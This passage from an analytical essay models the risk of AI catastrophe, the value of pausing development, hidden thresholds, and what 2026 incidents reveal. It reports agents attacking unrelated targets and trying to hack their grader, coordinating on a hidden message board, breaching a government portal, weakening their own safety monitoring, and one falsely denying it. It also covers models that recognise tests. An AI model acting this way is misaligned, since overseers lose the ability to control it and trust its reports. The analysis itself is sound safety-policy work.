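| Safety research during the pause | Hazard saved by the first month | Catastrophe risk after a 12-month pause at the start | Pausing stops paying after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dedicated computing power | 0.057 | 57% | Month 14.8 |
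| Usual 5% of computing power | 0.117 | 40% | Month 15.9 |
| 55%, including capability research's share | 0.255 | 15% | Month 16.7 |

Some learning continues in the first row because Gan assumes that half of the usual progress, such as what a company learns from studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. Moving capability researchers' computing power to safety gives safety research 11 times its usual amount but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast as usual.

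A late pause does worse because the current system is already dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. In this scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. At month 15.9, a month of pausing adds as much hazard as a month of ordinary research would remove.

These dates don't depend on the total risk being 75 percent. If every hazard is smaller by the same proportion, A and w shrink together, and v still changes sign on the same date. This matters because most estimates of the danger are lower than the AI Futures Project's. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent. With a full-speed risk of 10 percent and equally productive research, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

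The value v doesn't count what people lose while they wait, including the roughly 5 million deaths a month on which Bostrom bases his objection to pausing. In Gan's scenario, the first month of a pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. If losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people, that saves about 230 million lives on average. The lives saved would equal the month's deaths only if research were far less productive than Gan assumes, removing about 0.4 percent of later hazard in a month at a 75 percent risk, or about 0.9 percent at a 10 percent risk.

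If research achieves nothing, v is −w, and the same 12-month pause would raise the risk slightly, from 75 to 76 percent. But Gan finds that if computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory can pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster, and the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything. That result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If faster progress were disproportionately dangerous, the rush after a pause could increase the risk.

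Uncertainty about research productivity also limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the total hazard from all companies below about 5 percent a month and delay no stage of development by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final system's state hazard is 57 times that limit before safety research reduces it. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, the necessary research would take at least 17.2 of the 30 available months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can achieve both goals.

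Waiting and running can also work together, because stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If research becomes three times as productive over the sprint, pausing at the start is still best. If instead half of the early safety knowledge is no longer useful by the end, the best start moves only to month 2.1. If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. So in Gan's model, Bostrom's argument for pausing late, once researchers can study the system they intend to launch, needs fairly strong assumptions, and even then the gain from waiting is small.

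## What if the danger is an unknown threshold, or shows itself late?

Until now the planner has mostly faced an unknown hazard rate, where a dangerous technology could kill at any time while it runs. But AI might instead be harmless below some unknown level of capability and catastrophic above it. This would be a pure step hazard, since only moving to a new level is dangerous. Surviving the move proves that the levels reached so far are safe, but not that higher ones are.

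Economists have studied such thresholds, or tipping points, mainly in nature. In *The Economics of Tipping Points*, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) give the example of a shallow lake where nutrients slowly build up until the clear water turns murky.

### Safe steps can make the next one more dangerous

If capability runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, the first unit of progress has a 10 percent chance of triggering the catastrophe. After 8 safe units, the threshold must lie in the last 2, so the next unit has a 50 percent chance. After 9, the next unit is certain to trigger it.

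The threshold hasn't moved. Each safe unit rules out one place where it could have been, and the places that remain share all the probability. If F(s) is the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below level s, the chance that the next unit triggers the catastrophe is

[F(s + 1) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

If the hazard rate is unknown but constant, survival lowers the expected hazard because last year is a fair sample of next year. If the danger is instead an unknown threshold, a safe level is not a sample of the level above it. And if crossing the threshold kills at once, staying longer at the same level adds no evidence, so surviving ten years at level 8 is no more informative than surviving the first day there.

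Whether the chance rises or falls depends on the prior. The four priors below all give the first unit a 10 percent chance of triggering the catastrophe.

| Belief about the threshold | Chance for the first unit | After 4 safe units | After 8 safe units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 10 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Same known danger in every unit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Same danger in every unit, but nobody knows how much | 10% | 7% | 6% |
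| Even chance of no threshold; otherwise anywhere from 0 to 5 | 10% | 17% | 0% |

The third row uses the gamma prior again, with α = 1, β = 9 and units of capability in place of years. Here, each unit passed safely is evidence that danger is thinly spread, so the chance falls. In general, the chance falls if the planner gives enough weight to thresholds that are very far away or don't exist.

The first and last rows give identical chances for the first five units, so we couldn't determine which is right from any record up to level 5. After that, only one of the two planners faces any danger, and that danger grows.

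### Any experiment should be made at once

To see what the planner should do, add some benefits. Welfare is 1 a year at level 0, and each unit of capability adds 0.2 a year. Crossing the threshold kills everyone immediately. With the first prior and a discount rate of 2 percent, moving from level 0 to level x and staying there is worth

(1 − x/10) · (1 + 0.2x) / 0.02.

Staying at level 0 is worth 50. The best plan is to move to level 2.5, which is worth 56.25 and has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction.

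A planner who inherits level 6 should stay there. Level 6 has proved safe and is worth 110, while going one unit further would have a 25 percent chance of destroying everything. The right place to stop therefore depends on where the planner starts.

Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found that if an unknown level of greenhouse gas pollution triggers a harmful event, there is a range of levels at which society should hold pollution steady. If pollution starts outside that range, society should move it to the nearer end. A planner who ignored the risk would aim for the same level from every starting point. At the bottom of the range, the benefit of a little more pollution no longer outweighs the risk of crossing the threshold. At the top, pollution is as high as anyone would want even if there were no threshold.

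The planner should also make the whole move at once. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, shows this for people who share a freshwater reservoir that saltwater will ruin if they draw too much in any one period. Diekert calls their learning "affirmative", because after a safe increase they learn only that it was safe, not how close they came to the threshold. Covering the same distance in two moves carries the same total risk as covering it in one, so splitting a worthwhile move only postpones the benefit. A move that isn't worth making today won't be worth making tomorrow either, because standing still provides no new information.

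The more people already know to be safe, the less they should add. Diekert works out an example in which the utility of water is the square root of its amount and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10. If people value next year 5 percent less than this year, Diekert's formula gives a first step of 3.5 when they start from nothing. The step shrinks to 1.5 if they already know that 2 units are safe, and they should take no step if they know that about 3.4 or more are safe.

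In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) use a numerical model of the climate and the economy to recommend a more gradual policy. Their policymaker learns about the threshold each period by watching how the climate responds. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by more as time passes, and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. According to Diekert, learning takes many steps in their model because a larger overshoot of the threshold does more damage and because the economy can't change its stock of capital quickly.

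Only the slow adjustment carries over easily to AI. Developers can't jump to any capability they like, so they have to advance in steps. But extinction is equally bad however far they overshoot the threshold, so small steps, like partial use of a technology, reduce the risk only if they bring warnings or give safety research time to catch up.

The prior matters at least as much as the pace. With the same benefits, the planner should stop at level 2.5 under the first prior in the table and at about 4.5 under the second. Under the last two, the planner should go straight to level 10, accepting roughly a 50 percent chance of extinction for a threefold rise in welfare. Diekert's proofs assume that the danger per unit never falls as people advance, which excludes those last two priors. Physics gives some guidance about where climate thresholds may lie, but it is hard to see what would give similar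 guidance for AI.

### A catastrophe may already be under way

All of this assumes that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect. But the Greenland ice sheet could pass the point of no return decades before anyone could tell. An AI system could likewise acquire a dangerous goal, or copy itself somewhere out of reach, long before it did visible harm.

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) build a model around this delay. A planner raises or lowers a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Raising it to an untried level may trigger a catastrophe, which then appears at a constant rate α. Nobody observes the triggering, only the catastrophe, so the planner may not find out until much later that a new level triggered one.

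They define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't appeared yet. For a single step that had a probability f of triggering it, the legacy after t quiet years is

π = f·exp(−αt) / [1 − f + f·exp(−αt)].

Here the planner updates on survival as in the two-state example, except that the updating starts with the step and continues even if the planner stops.

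Suppose a step had a 10 percent chance of triggering a disaster, and triggered disasters appear at a rate of 20 percent a year. After five quiet years, the chance that one is under way is 3.9 percent. Liski and Salanié assume that this rate, α, is known and constant to keep the mathematics manageable, and the reassurance from quiet years depends heavily on that assumption. The last column assumes instead that half of all triggered disasters appear at only 2 percent a year.

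| Quiet years since the step | Chance that a disaster is under way | If half of disasters are slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.7% |

After 20 years nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the slow kind.

When there have been several steps, each contributes the prior probability that it crossed the threshold, multiplied by exp(−α × its age). The legacy is the total of these contributions divided by the sum of that total and the prior probability that the threshold still lies ahead. Recent steps therefore count for much more than old ones. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a planner who has just reached level 4 has a legacy of 40 percent after a single leap, but 21 percent after taking one unit every five years. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, also argue that two planners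 at the same level, with equally clean records, should hold different beliefs if one of them arrived more recently.

If AI capability grows much faster than its harms appear, a record without observed harm is mostly evidence about systems that are no longer the most advanced.

### Press on, or cut back and return?

Earlier economists mostly assumed an answer to the question of legacy. Some models assume the catastrophe has already been triggered, so the planner can only prepare for it. Others assume that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect, so a planner who is still alive knows that no past step has triggered anything. Liski and Salanié show that these are two extremes of one problem, with legacies of 1 and 0 respectively.

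Q_D is the level to aim for if the catastrophe is certainly coming, and Q_E is the level at which to stop experimenting if it certainly hasn't been triggered. The best policy depends on which is higher.

Q_D is the higher one when holding back would do little to soften the catastrophe. The planner should then raise the stock steadily and stop somewhere between Q_E and Q_D. If the planner stops at a definite date, it should be at the level Q where

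G(Q) = α/(α + r) · [(1 − π)·h(Q)·D(Q) + π·D′(Q)].

G is the lasting gain from going slightly further, r is the discount rate, and h is the chance per unit that the threshold lies just ahead. D is the loss if the catastrophe strikes at level Q, and D′ is how much that loss grows when Q is slightly higher. Going further risks the whole loss D if no catastrophe is under way, but only makes the catastrophe somewhat worse if it is already coming. The legacy π sets the weight on each possibility, and α/(α + r) discounts the harm in both cases because it comes later.

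In this case, a higher legacy makes the planner bolder. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If disaster is probably coming anyway, the planner may as well enjoy the benefits until it arrives. In one of their climate examples, a legacy above a critical value leads the planner to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

Extinction fits this case if nothing can stop a catastrophe once it has begun. In the threshold example, a delay averaging five years raises the best level from 2.5 to 3, because the benefits continue for a while even after catastrophe becomes unavoidable. The chance that it is already unavoidable adds very little reason to go further: a planner at level 2 should go on to 2.9 if the world reached that level long ago, and to 3 if it has only just reached it.

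The advice reverses if cutting back would greatly reduce the damage. Q_D is then below Q_E, and a planner with a high enough legacy should retreat first. The planner runs no new experiments during the retreat, so each quiet year lowers the legacy. Eventually the threat from the past is small enough for the planner to return. If the highest level tried so far is below Q_E, the planner should then go beyond it and start experimenting again. If that level is above Q_E, the planner should return to it and go no further. Experimentation can therefore stop and later resume without any change in the planner's goals.

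An example using the numbers from the two-state example shows how long the retreat might last. Developers have just taken a step that had a 10 percent chance of triggering a disaster. If triggered, the disaster appears at a rate of 20 percent a year. Running the new system adds 0.2 a year to welfare. If the disaster appears while the system is running, everyone dies. If it appears while the system is off, it reveals the danger without doing harm, and the planner keeps a halted world worth 50.

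Running for another moment is worthwhile only if 0.2 is more than π × 0.2 × 50, so the legacy π must be below 2 percent. The planner should therefore switch the system off for about eight and a half years and then switch it on again. That plan is worth 56.9, compared with 54.5 for running throughout and 50 for halting forever. Even with the system off, years without a disaster are evidence that the step did not trigger one, because a disaster it had already triggered would appear whether or not the system was on.

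At a legacy of 10 percent, switching off is worthwhile even if it probably won't work, as long as it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing the deaths. So a fatalist who wants to keep the technology running has to be fairly confident that switching it off would be futile. It might be futile for an AI that had already spread beyond anyone's control, but probably not for a dangerous model still running in its developer's data centre.

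Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. A planner who puts more weight on economic output lets infections rise, and they end up higher when the initial legacy is higher. A planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths imposes a complete lockdown at first and relaxes it as time passes without a collapse. Infections then return to their starting level whether the initial legacy was 10, 50 or 90 percent, but the lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher.

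They suggest that such beliefs could help explain why Sweden's response to Covid-19 was much looser than Finland's or Norway's. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which resembles a belief in a high legacy. However, they infer these beliefs from public statements and the policies themselves.

Diekert also considers delay and finds that people should still do any experimenting immediately. The two results are compatible because nothing Diekert's water users do beforehand changes how bad the disaster is, so they have no reason to retreat and later return.

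### Why a plan might not last, and whether a cap would help

A planner facing a hidden threshold may also be tempted to abandon the original plan. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) studies a technology whose hazard rate jumps permanently, without anyone noticing, once cumulative use passes an unknown tipping point.

The planner values future benefits according to the chance of surviving to enjoy them. Low use in later years would keep that chance high, so the planner would like to commit to low use now. But when those years arrive, the planner has reason to use more than the plan allowed. Martimort and Guillouet argue that a cap fixed for a set period can limit the damage, and they give Switzerland's four-year ban on growing genetically modified crops as an example. A cap is most useful when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, since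 that is when planners are tempted to start too fast. If people would notice immediately when the tipping point was crossed, the planner would keep to the original plan and a cap would only restrict use needlessly.

A hidden threshold alone does not cause the problem. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort show that a planner can reach the best outcome by committing in advance to a rule that ties current use to total past use. Along the planned path, the planner can tell from the total how long the world has survived, and therefore what to believe. The earlier planner kept moving the stopping date only because they kept returning to the original prior.

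Real governments may well behave like that planner, because the people in charge change. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a series of officials who each serve very briefly and start with the same fixed belief, ignoring the evidence from the years already survived. With a 10 percent prior and a hazard of 20 percent a year beyond the tipping point, an official who takes over after five quiet years should think there is a 3.9 percent chance that the world has already crossed it, but still thinks the chance is 10 percent.

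Too much pessimism leads these officials to take more risk. In the model, passing the tipping point raises the hazard once, and further use does not raise it again, so someone who thinks the world has probably passed it sees little left to protect. Survival is evidence that the tipping point is still ahead, so it should make a planner more careful, whereas under an unknown constant hazard it should make a planner less careful. Guillouet and Martimort find that if officials are initially too pessimistic, society gains from an early cap on use, at least when the furthest possible tipping point is either very near or very distant. If officials are too optimistic, a minimum level of use may be better than a cap.

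Their results also depend on what later officials can observe. In a 2024 version of *Acting in the Darkness*, officials see the accumulated total but can't tell whether a predecessor departed from the expected path. They then remain too hopeful that the tipping point has not yet been crossed, so they use the technology too little, which a cap would not correct.

The most important limit of these models for AI is that everyone in them agrees a tipping point exists. An "optimist" in the models thinks it still lies ahead and is therefore careful. Many people who are optimistic about AI doubt there is any such point and would want to go faster, so the case for a minimum level of use does not apply to them. The argument about forgetting is easier to apply to AI. Guillouet and Martimort expect institutions that keep their knowledge when governments change, such as independent agencies with long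 horizons, to need blunt caps less.

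## What has running AI so far shown about its hazard?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo write in *Technology Speed Limits* that this call "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. The version cited here dates from June 2026, before the year's most serious incidents became public.

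The lack of harm so far is weak evidence that AI is safe. In the two-state example, a dangerous technology has a 69 percent chance of causing no harm in the 3.7 years from the letter to December 2026, so getting through that period lowers the probability of danger only from 10 to 7.1 percent. Even that small reduction depends on treating the AI of 2023 and the AI of 2026 as the same technology.

### Does a safe record carry over to the next model?

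AI has changed a lot in that time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that requires them to reproduce results, and had nearly solved it 15 months later. The testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

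The whole record is evidence about the next model if every generation has the same hazard, but none of it is if each generation's hazard is unrelated to the last. The table applies these two extreme assumptions to 3.7 years of survival, starting from a 10 percent probability of danger. The 92 percent in the last row is the average yearly hazard in the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff.

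| Yearly hazard if AI is dangerous | Probability of danger if the record carries over fully | If none of it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 92% | 0.4% | 10% |

Whether the record carries over matters a great deal if the danger is fast, but hardly at all if it is slow, because 3.7 years is too short to learn much about a slow danger. But people who expect a very high hazard generally expect it from systems that don't exist yet, so they have no reason to accept the middle column. A planner who gives even odds to the two extremes would put the probability of danger in the last row at about 5 percent, nearly all of it due to the chance that the record doesn't carry over.

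Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, researchers had little to learn from a pause in 2023, but a long record without harm from such models also can't show that more capable models are harmless.

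Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. Success at one stage doesn't remove the need to do this again at the next.

Incidents of misbehavior in weak AI systems should be better evidence about later systems than the absence of a catastrophe so far. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system needs both a tendency to act against its developers' wishes and the capability to do lasting damage. Weak systems would have caused no catastrophe even if they had a strong tendency to misbehave, so their survival record provides little evidence about that tendency. Incidents provide more, and if developers train the next model in much the same way, it may well share the tendency and have more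 capability.

### The warnings of 2026

Calling today's AI "dangerous" has to mean that stronger systems built in much the same way would eventually kill everyone. Nobody has measured how much more likely any of the warnings below would be if AI were dangerous in this sense, so the ratios are rough judgments.

The incident that changed Amodei's mind involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of hacking ability, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared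 message board, and that the company discovered the board only after the hack.

On the benign reading, OpenAI gave its agents a hacking task in a badly sealed environment, and they hacked more than they were meant to. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behaviour in systems with no goals beyond the test. But we would also expect to see agents coordinating and attacking their overseers early on if stronger systems were going to escape control. The incident is perhaps 1.5 to 4 times as likely if AI is dangerous as it is if AI is not.

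Amodei worries less about the damage this swarm did than about what a more capable one could do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The average harm per incident could then rise steeply even if the rate of incidents stayed the same.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that runs huge numbers of agents will see some misbehaviour even if AI is safe, so a typical case is only weak evidence of danger. If each case is 1.2 times as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, 19 independent cases would multiply the odds of danger by 32 and raise a 10 percent probability to 78 percent.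 If all 19 came from one fault in training, they would count as only one case and raise it to 12 percent. The clustering in May and June could mean that the cases share a cause, or that OpenAI looked harder at that period.

On their own, the 19 harmless incidents are also too few to rule out a high risk per incident. If each had a 15 percent chance of being fatal to humanity, we would still have about a 5 percent chance of surviving all 19. Nobody seriously thinks these incidents were that dangerous, but that confidence comes from knowing what the agents could do, and it will not automatically apply to stronger agents.

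In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An agent that is merely too persistent could do this if it had broad internet access and found a poorly secured portal. Dangerous AI would probably not do it much more often, so the breach may be anywhere from 1 to 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. The breach is a serious failure of security and disclosure, but it is weak evidence about extinction.

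The monitoring cases look more informative. On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A safe agent might well remove a monitor that slowed down its work. The false denial is harder to explain that way, though language models often make false statements about their own actions for no apparent reason. Here too, a ratio between 1.5 and 4 seems reasonable.

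If the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the monitoring cases are independent, they multiply the odds of danger by 2.25 to 24. A planner who started with a 10 percent probability of danger would end up between 20 and 73 percent. In the two-state example with ambiguous warnings, the planner should halt above 31 percent. That threshold falls within the range, so people who agree on every fact about these incidents could still disagree about whether to halt.

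The monitoring cases also weaken the evidence from months without a warning. If agents can switch off monitoring, or share a message board for months before anyone finds it, warning signs may have gone unnoticed in some of those months.

### How far apart are the estimates?

Most published estimates of the danger come from judgment. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years, and the mean was 14.4 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. It is also more relevant to a planner, whose expected hazard is an average.

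A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-run risks. Its AI specialists gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI before the end of the century. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. Amodei has put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 percent.

The table spreads four of these estimates evenly over the years they cover.

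| Source | Chance of catastrophe | Period | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, median | 3% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 100 years | 0.05% |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 18 months | 92% |

The highest hazard is nearly 20,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from how the estimates define catastrophe, which is extinction in the first two rows, extinction or something similar in the third, and an irreversible AI takeover in the last. The estimates also cover different periods. The AI Futures Project's figure applies only to the 18-month takeoff that follows fully automated coding, while the others cover many decades in which a takeoff might happen slowly, safely or not at all. The surveys and the tournament also predate the incidents of 2026.

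The record so far gives little basis for choosing between these views. If the superforecasters' hazard is right, surviving these 3.7 years was almost certain. On the AI Futures Project's view, the dangerous period has not begun, because its members' median dates for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030. In Gan's scenario, which starts at that point, staying at that level of capability carries a hazard of 0.235 percent a month. Even if AI had been that dangerous since the 2023 letter, the chance of surviving until now would be 90 percent, leaving aside any danger from moving to higher capability.

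Surviving the takeoff itself would also provide little evidence of safety until near the end, because most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months. Suppose a planner gives even odds to that scenario and to a harmless takeoff. After 15 months without a catastrophe, the probability of the dangerous scenario has fallen only to 41 percent, and the chance of catastrophe in the next three months is about 27 percent. The planner is slightly more confident that the takeoff is harmless, but the danger per month is now about nine times its average over those 15 months.

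*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that building AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. The AI Futures Project would agree at least in part, since its estimate falls from 75 percent to about 40 percent under its proposed limits. This makes the past record harder to use, because it may overstate future risk if developers become more careful and understate it if they cut corners in a race.

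### Could anyone check a ceiling of 1 percent a month?

The example cap of 1 percent a month for each company comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. To get this figure, the project assumed three leading companies and a target of about 40 percent for the total risk. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which comes to 0.95 percent a month for each company when divided among three companies over 18 months. The project expects the risk to be lower early in the takeoff and higher later, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above 1 percent.

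A cap on monthly risk limits the total risk only if the number of months is limited too. If the cap slowed the takeoff to 30 months and each of the three companies stayed exactly at 1 percent a month, the total risk would be 59 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require an average of 0.57 percent a month per company.

Survival can't show whether a company is keeping to the cap of 1 percent a month. By the 3/T rule, it would take about 300 quiet months, or 25 years, to establish at 95 percent confidence that the hazard is below the cap. Even with pooled records from three companies with identical hazards, it would take more than eight years. Eighteen quiet months rule out only hazards above about 17 percent a month. A company running at five times the cap would have a 41 percent chance of getting through 18 months quietly, compared with 84 percent for a company exactly at the cap.

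Converted to an hourly rate, the 1 percent cap is about 14,000 times looser than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It is still far too strict for us to confirm that AI meets it just by surviving for the time available.

The AI Futures Project accepts that after-the-fact evaluation doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. It wants outside assessors with the same access as employees to estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The assessors might ask what the company would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if staff caught a model trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. Regulators would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates.

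Disagreement is now so wide that the choice of assessors could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, so the company fails, although two of the three think it is well within the limit. If the regulator trusts all three equally, averaging is still the right way to get the expected hazard for the coming month, but it would give the company a strong incentive to get the most worried assessor replaced. The project warns that companies will put pressure on the process, and notes that METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimates.

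In a later post on the project's blog, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on such assessments for now. Under the rule Westover discusses, companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before they deploy it. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Westover also compares waiting for a failed assessment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

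The same objection applies to a numerical ceiling if the number comes from similar assessments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also for the AI Futures Project, concedes that contested judgments about whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust the companies. That seems right, but it means experts would have to judge whether the risk is below the 1 percent ceiling, because nobody can measure it.

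### What would extra time bring?

Amodei argues that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four areas of work that the essay expects to benefit:

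- Operational excellence covers monitoring, secure test environments, and faults in training environments and data.
- Alignment work trains models to behave as intended.
- Interpretability studies what happens inside a model, somewhat as a brain scan does for a person.
- Testing and evaluation would develop a wider range of tests, because more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

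Better operations and alignment would mainly lower the hazard, while interpretability and testing would mainly reveal it. An interpretability tool that worked might clarify an ambiguous warning, for example by showing whether the agent that denied weakening its monitoring was lying or had lost track of what it had done.

An imperfect test can provide more evidence about the hazard than years of survival. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 70 percent of the time and a safe one fails it 10 percent of the time. A pass then cuts the odds of danger to a third of their previous value, as much as 11 years of survival would in the two-state example. But if a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass provides only as much evidence as about three years of survival. Research into whether models recognise tests may therefore be as valuable as the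 tests.

People disagree about how much a year or two would achieve. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that their plan to shift computing power away from capability research would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They call that "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

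In Gan's formula, the value of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is. The table applies the formula to pauses at the start of the takeoff, when the total risk at full speed is 75 percent. Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop, so the figures are only a rough guide to his proposal.

| Length of pause | Risk at the productivity Gan assumes | At half of it | At a tenth of it |
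|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 69% |
| 5 years | 3.5% | 14% | 61% |

In the first column, Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because two years greatly reduce the risk but don't make it very small. In the last column, two years barely reduce it. Gan sees Amodei's claim that research has become far more productive as a reason for optimism, but points out that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

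The measures proposed so far would cause a delay of much less than two years. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland projects that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company continued the practice throughout the takeoff.

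## Who should decide when the developer learns in private or races a rival?

So far we have assumed that a single planner sees all the evidence and takes all the harm into account. In practice, AI companies choose their own speed, see their own test results before anyone else does, and bear only part of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms move too fast even though everyone sees the same evidence. Private evidence and competition from a rival can each make this problem worse.

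### A little private learning can be worse than none

Suppose that scaling up a technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 4 if it is dangerous. The firm that owns it gets the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss. Society should scale up only if the probability of danger is below 20 percent, while the firm wants to scale up if it is below 50 percent. Both initially put the probability at 60 percent, so at first neither wants to go ahead.

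The firm then runs a private test. The test never fails a safe technology, but it may miss a dangerous one.

| Share of dangerous technologies the test catches | What the firm does after a pass | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Holds back | 0 |
| 40% | Scales up | −1.04 |
| 83% | Scales up | 0 |
| All | Scales up | 0.4 |

In the second row, a pass lowers the firm's estimate of the probability of danger from 60 to 47 percent. That is low enough for the firm but still far too high for society, which would have been better off if the firm had learned nothing.

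Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the worst way for a firm to learn, from society's standpoint, is one where only bad news can arrive and its absence makes the firm just confident enough to continue. They call this weak optimism. Survival evidence is similar, since each year without disaster makes the firm a little bolder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Whether that helps depends on how much the experience reveals, since learning a little may be worse than learning nothing.

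A tax on scaling up is unreliable because the right rate depends on what the firm has learned and how little it cares about the harm, and the regulator may know neither. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that without a hard limit on scale, society's worst-case loss is unbounded if the possible harm grows fast enough relative to the possible benefit.

### A cap on the pace of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* extends the analysis to a firm that learns both by scaling up, which is irreversible, and by waiting. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more, but the regulator doesn't know what else the firm has learned or how it learns.

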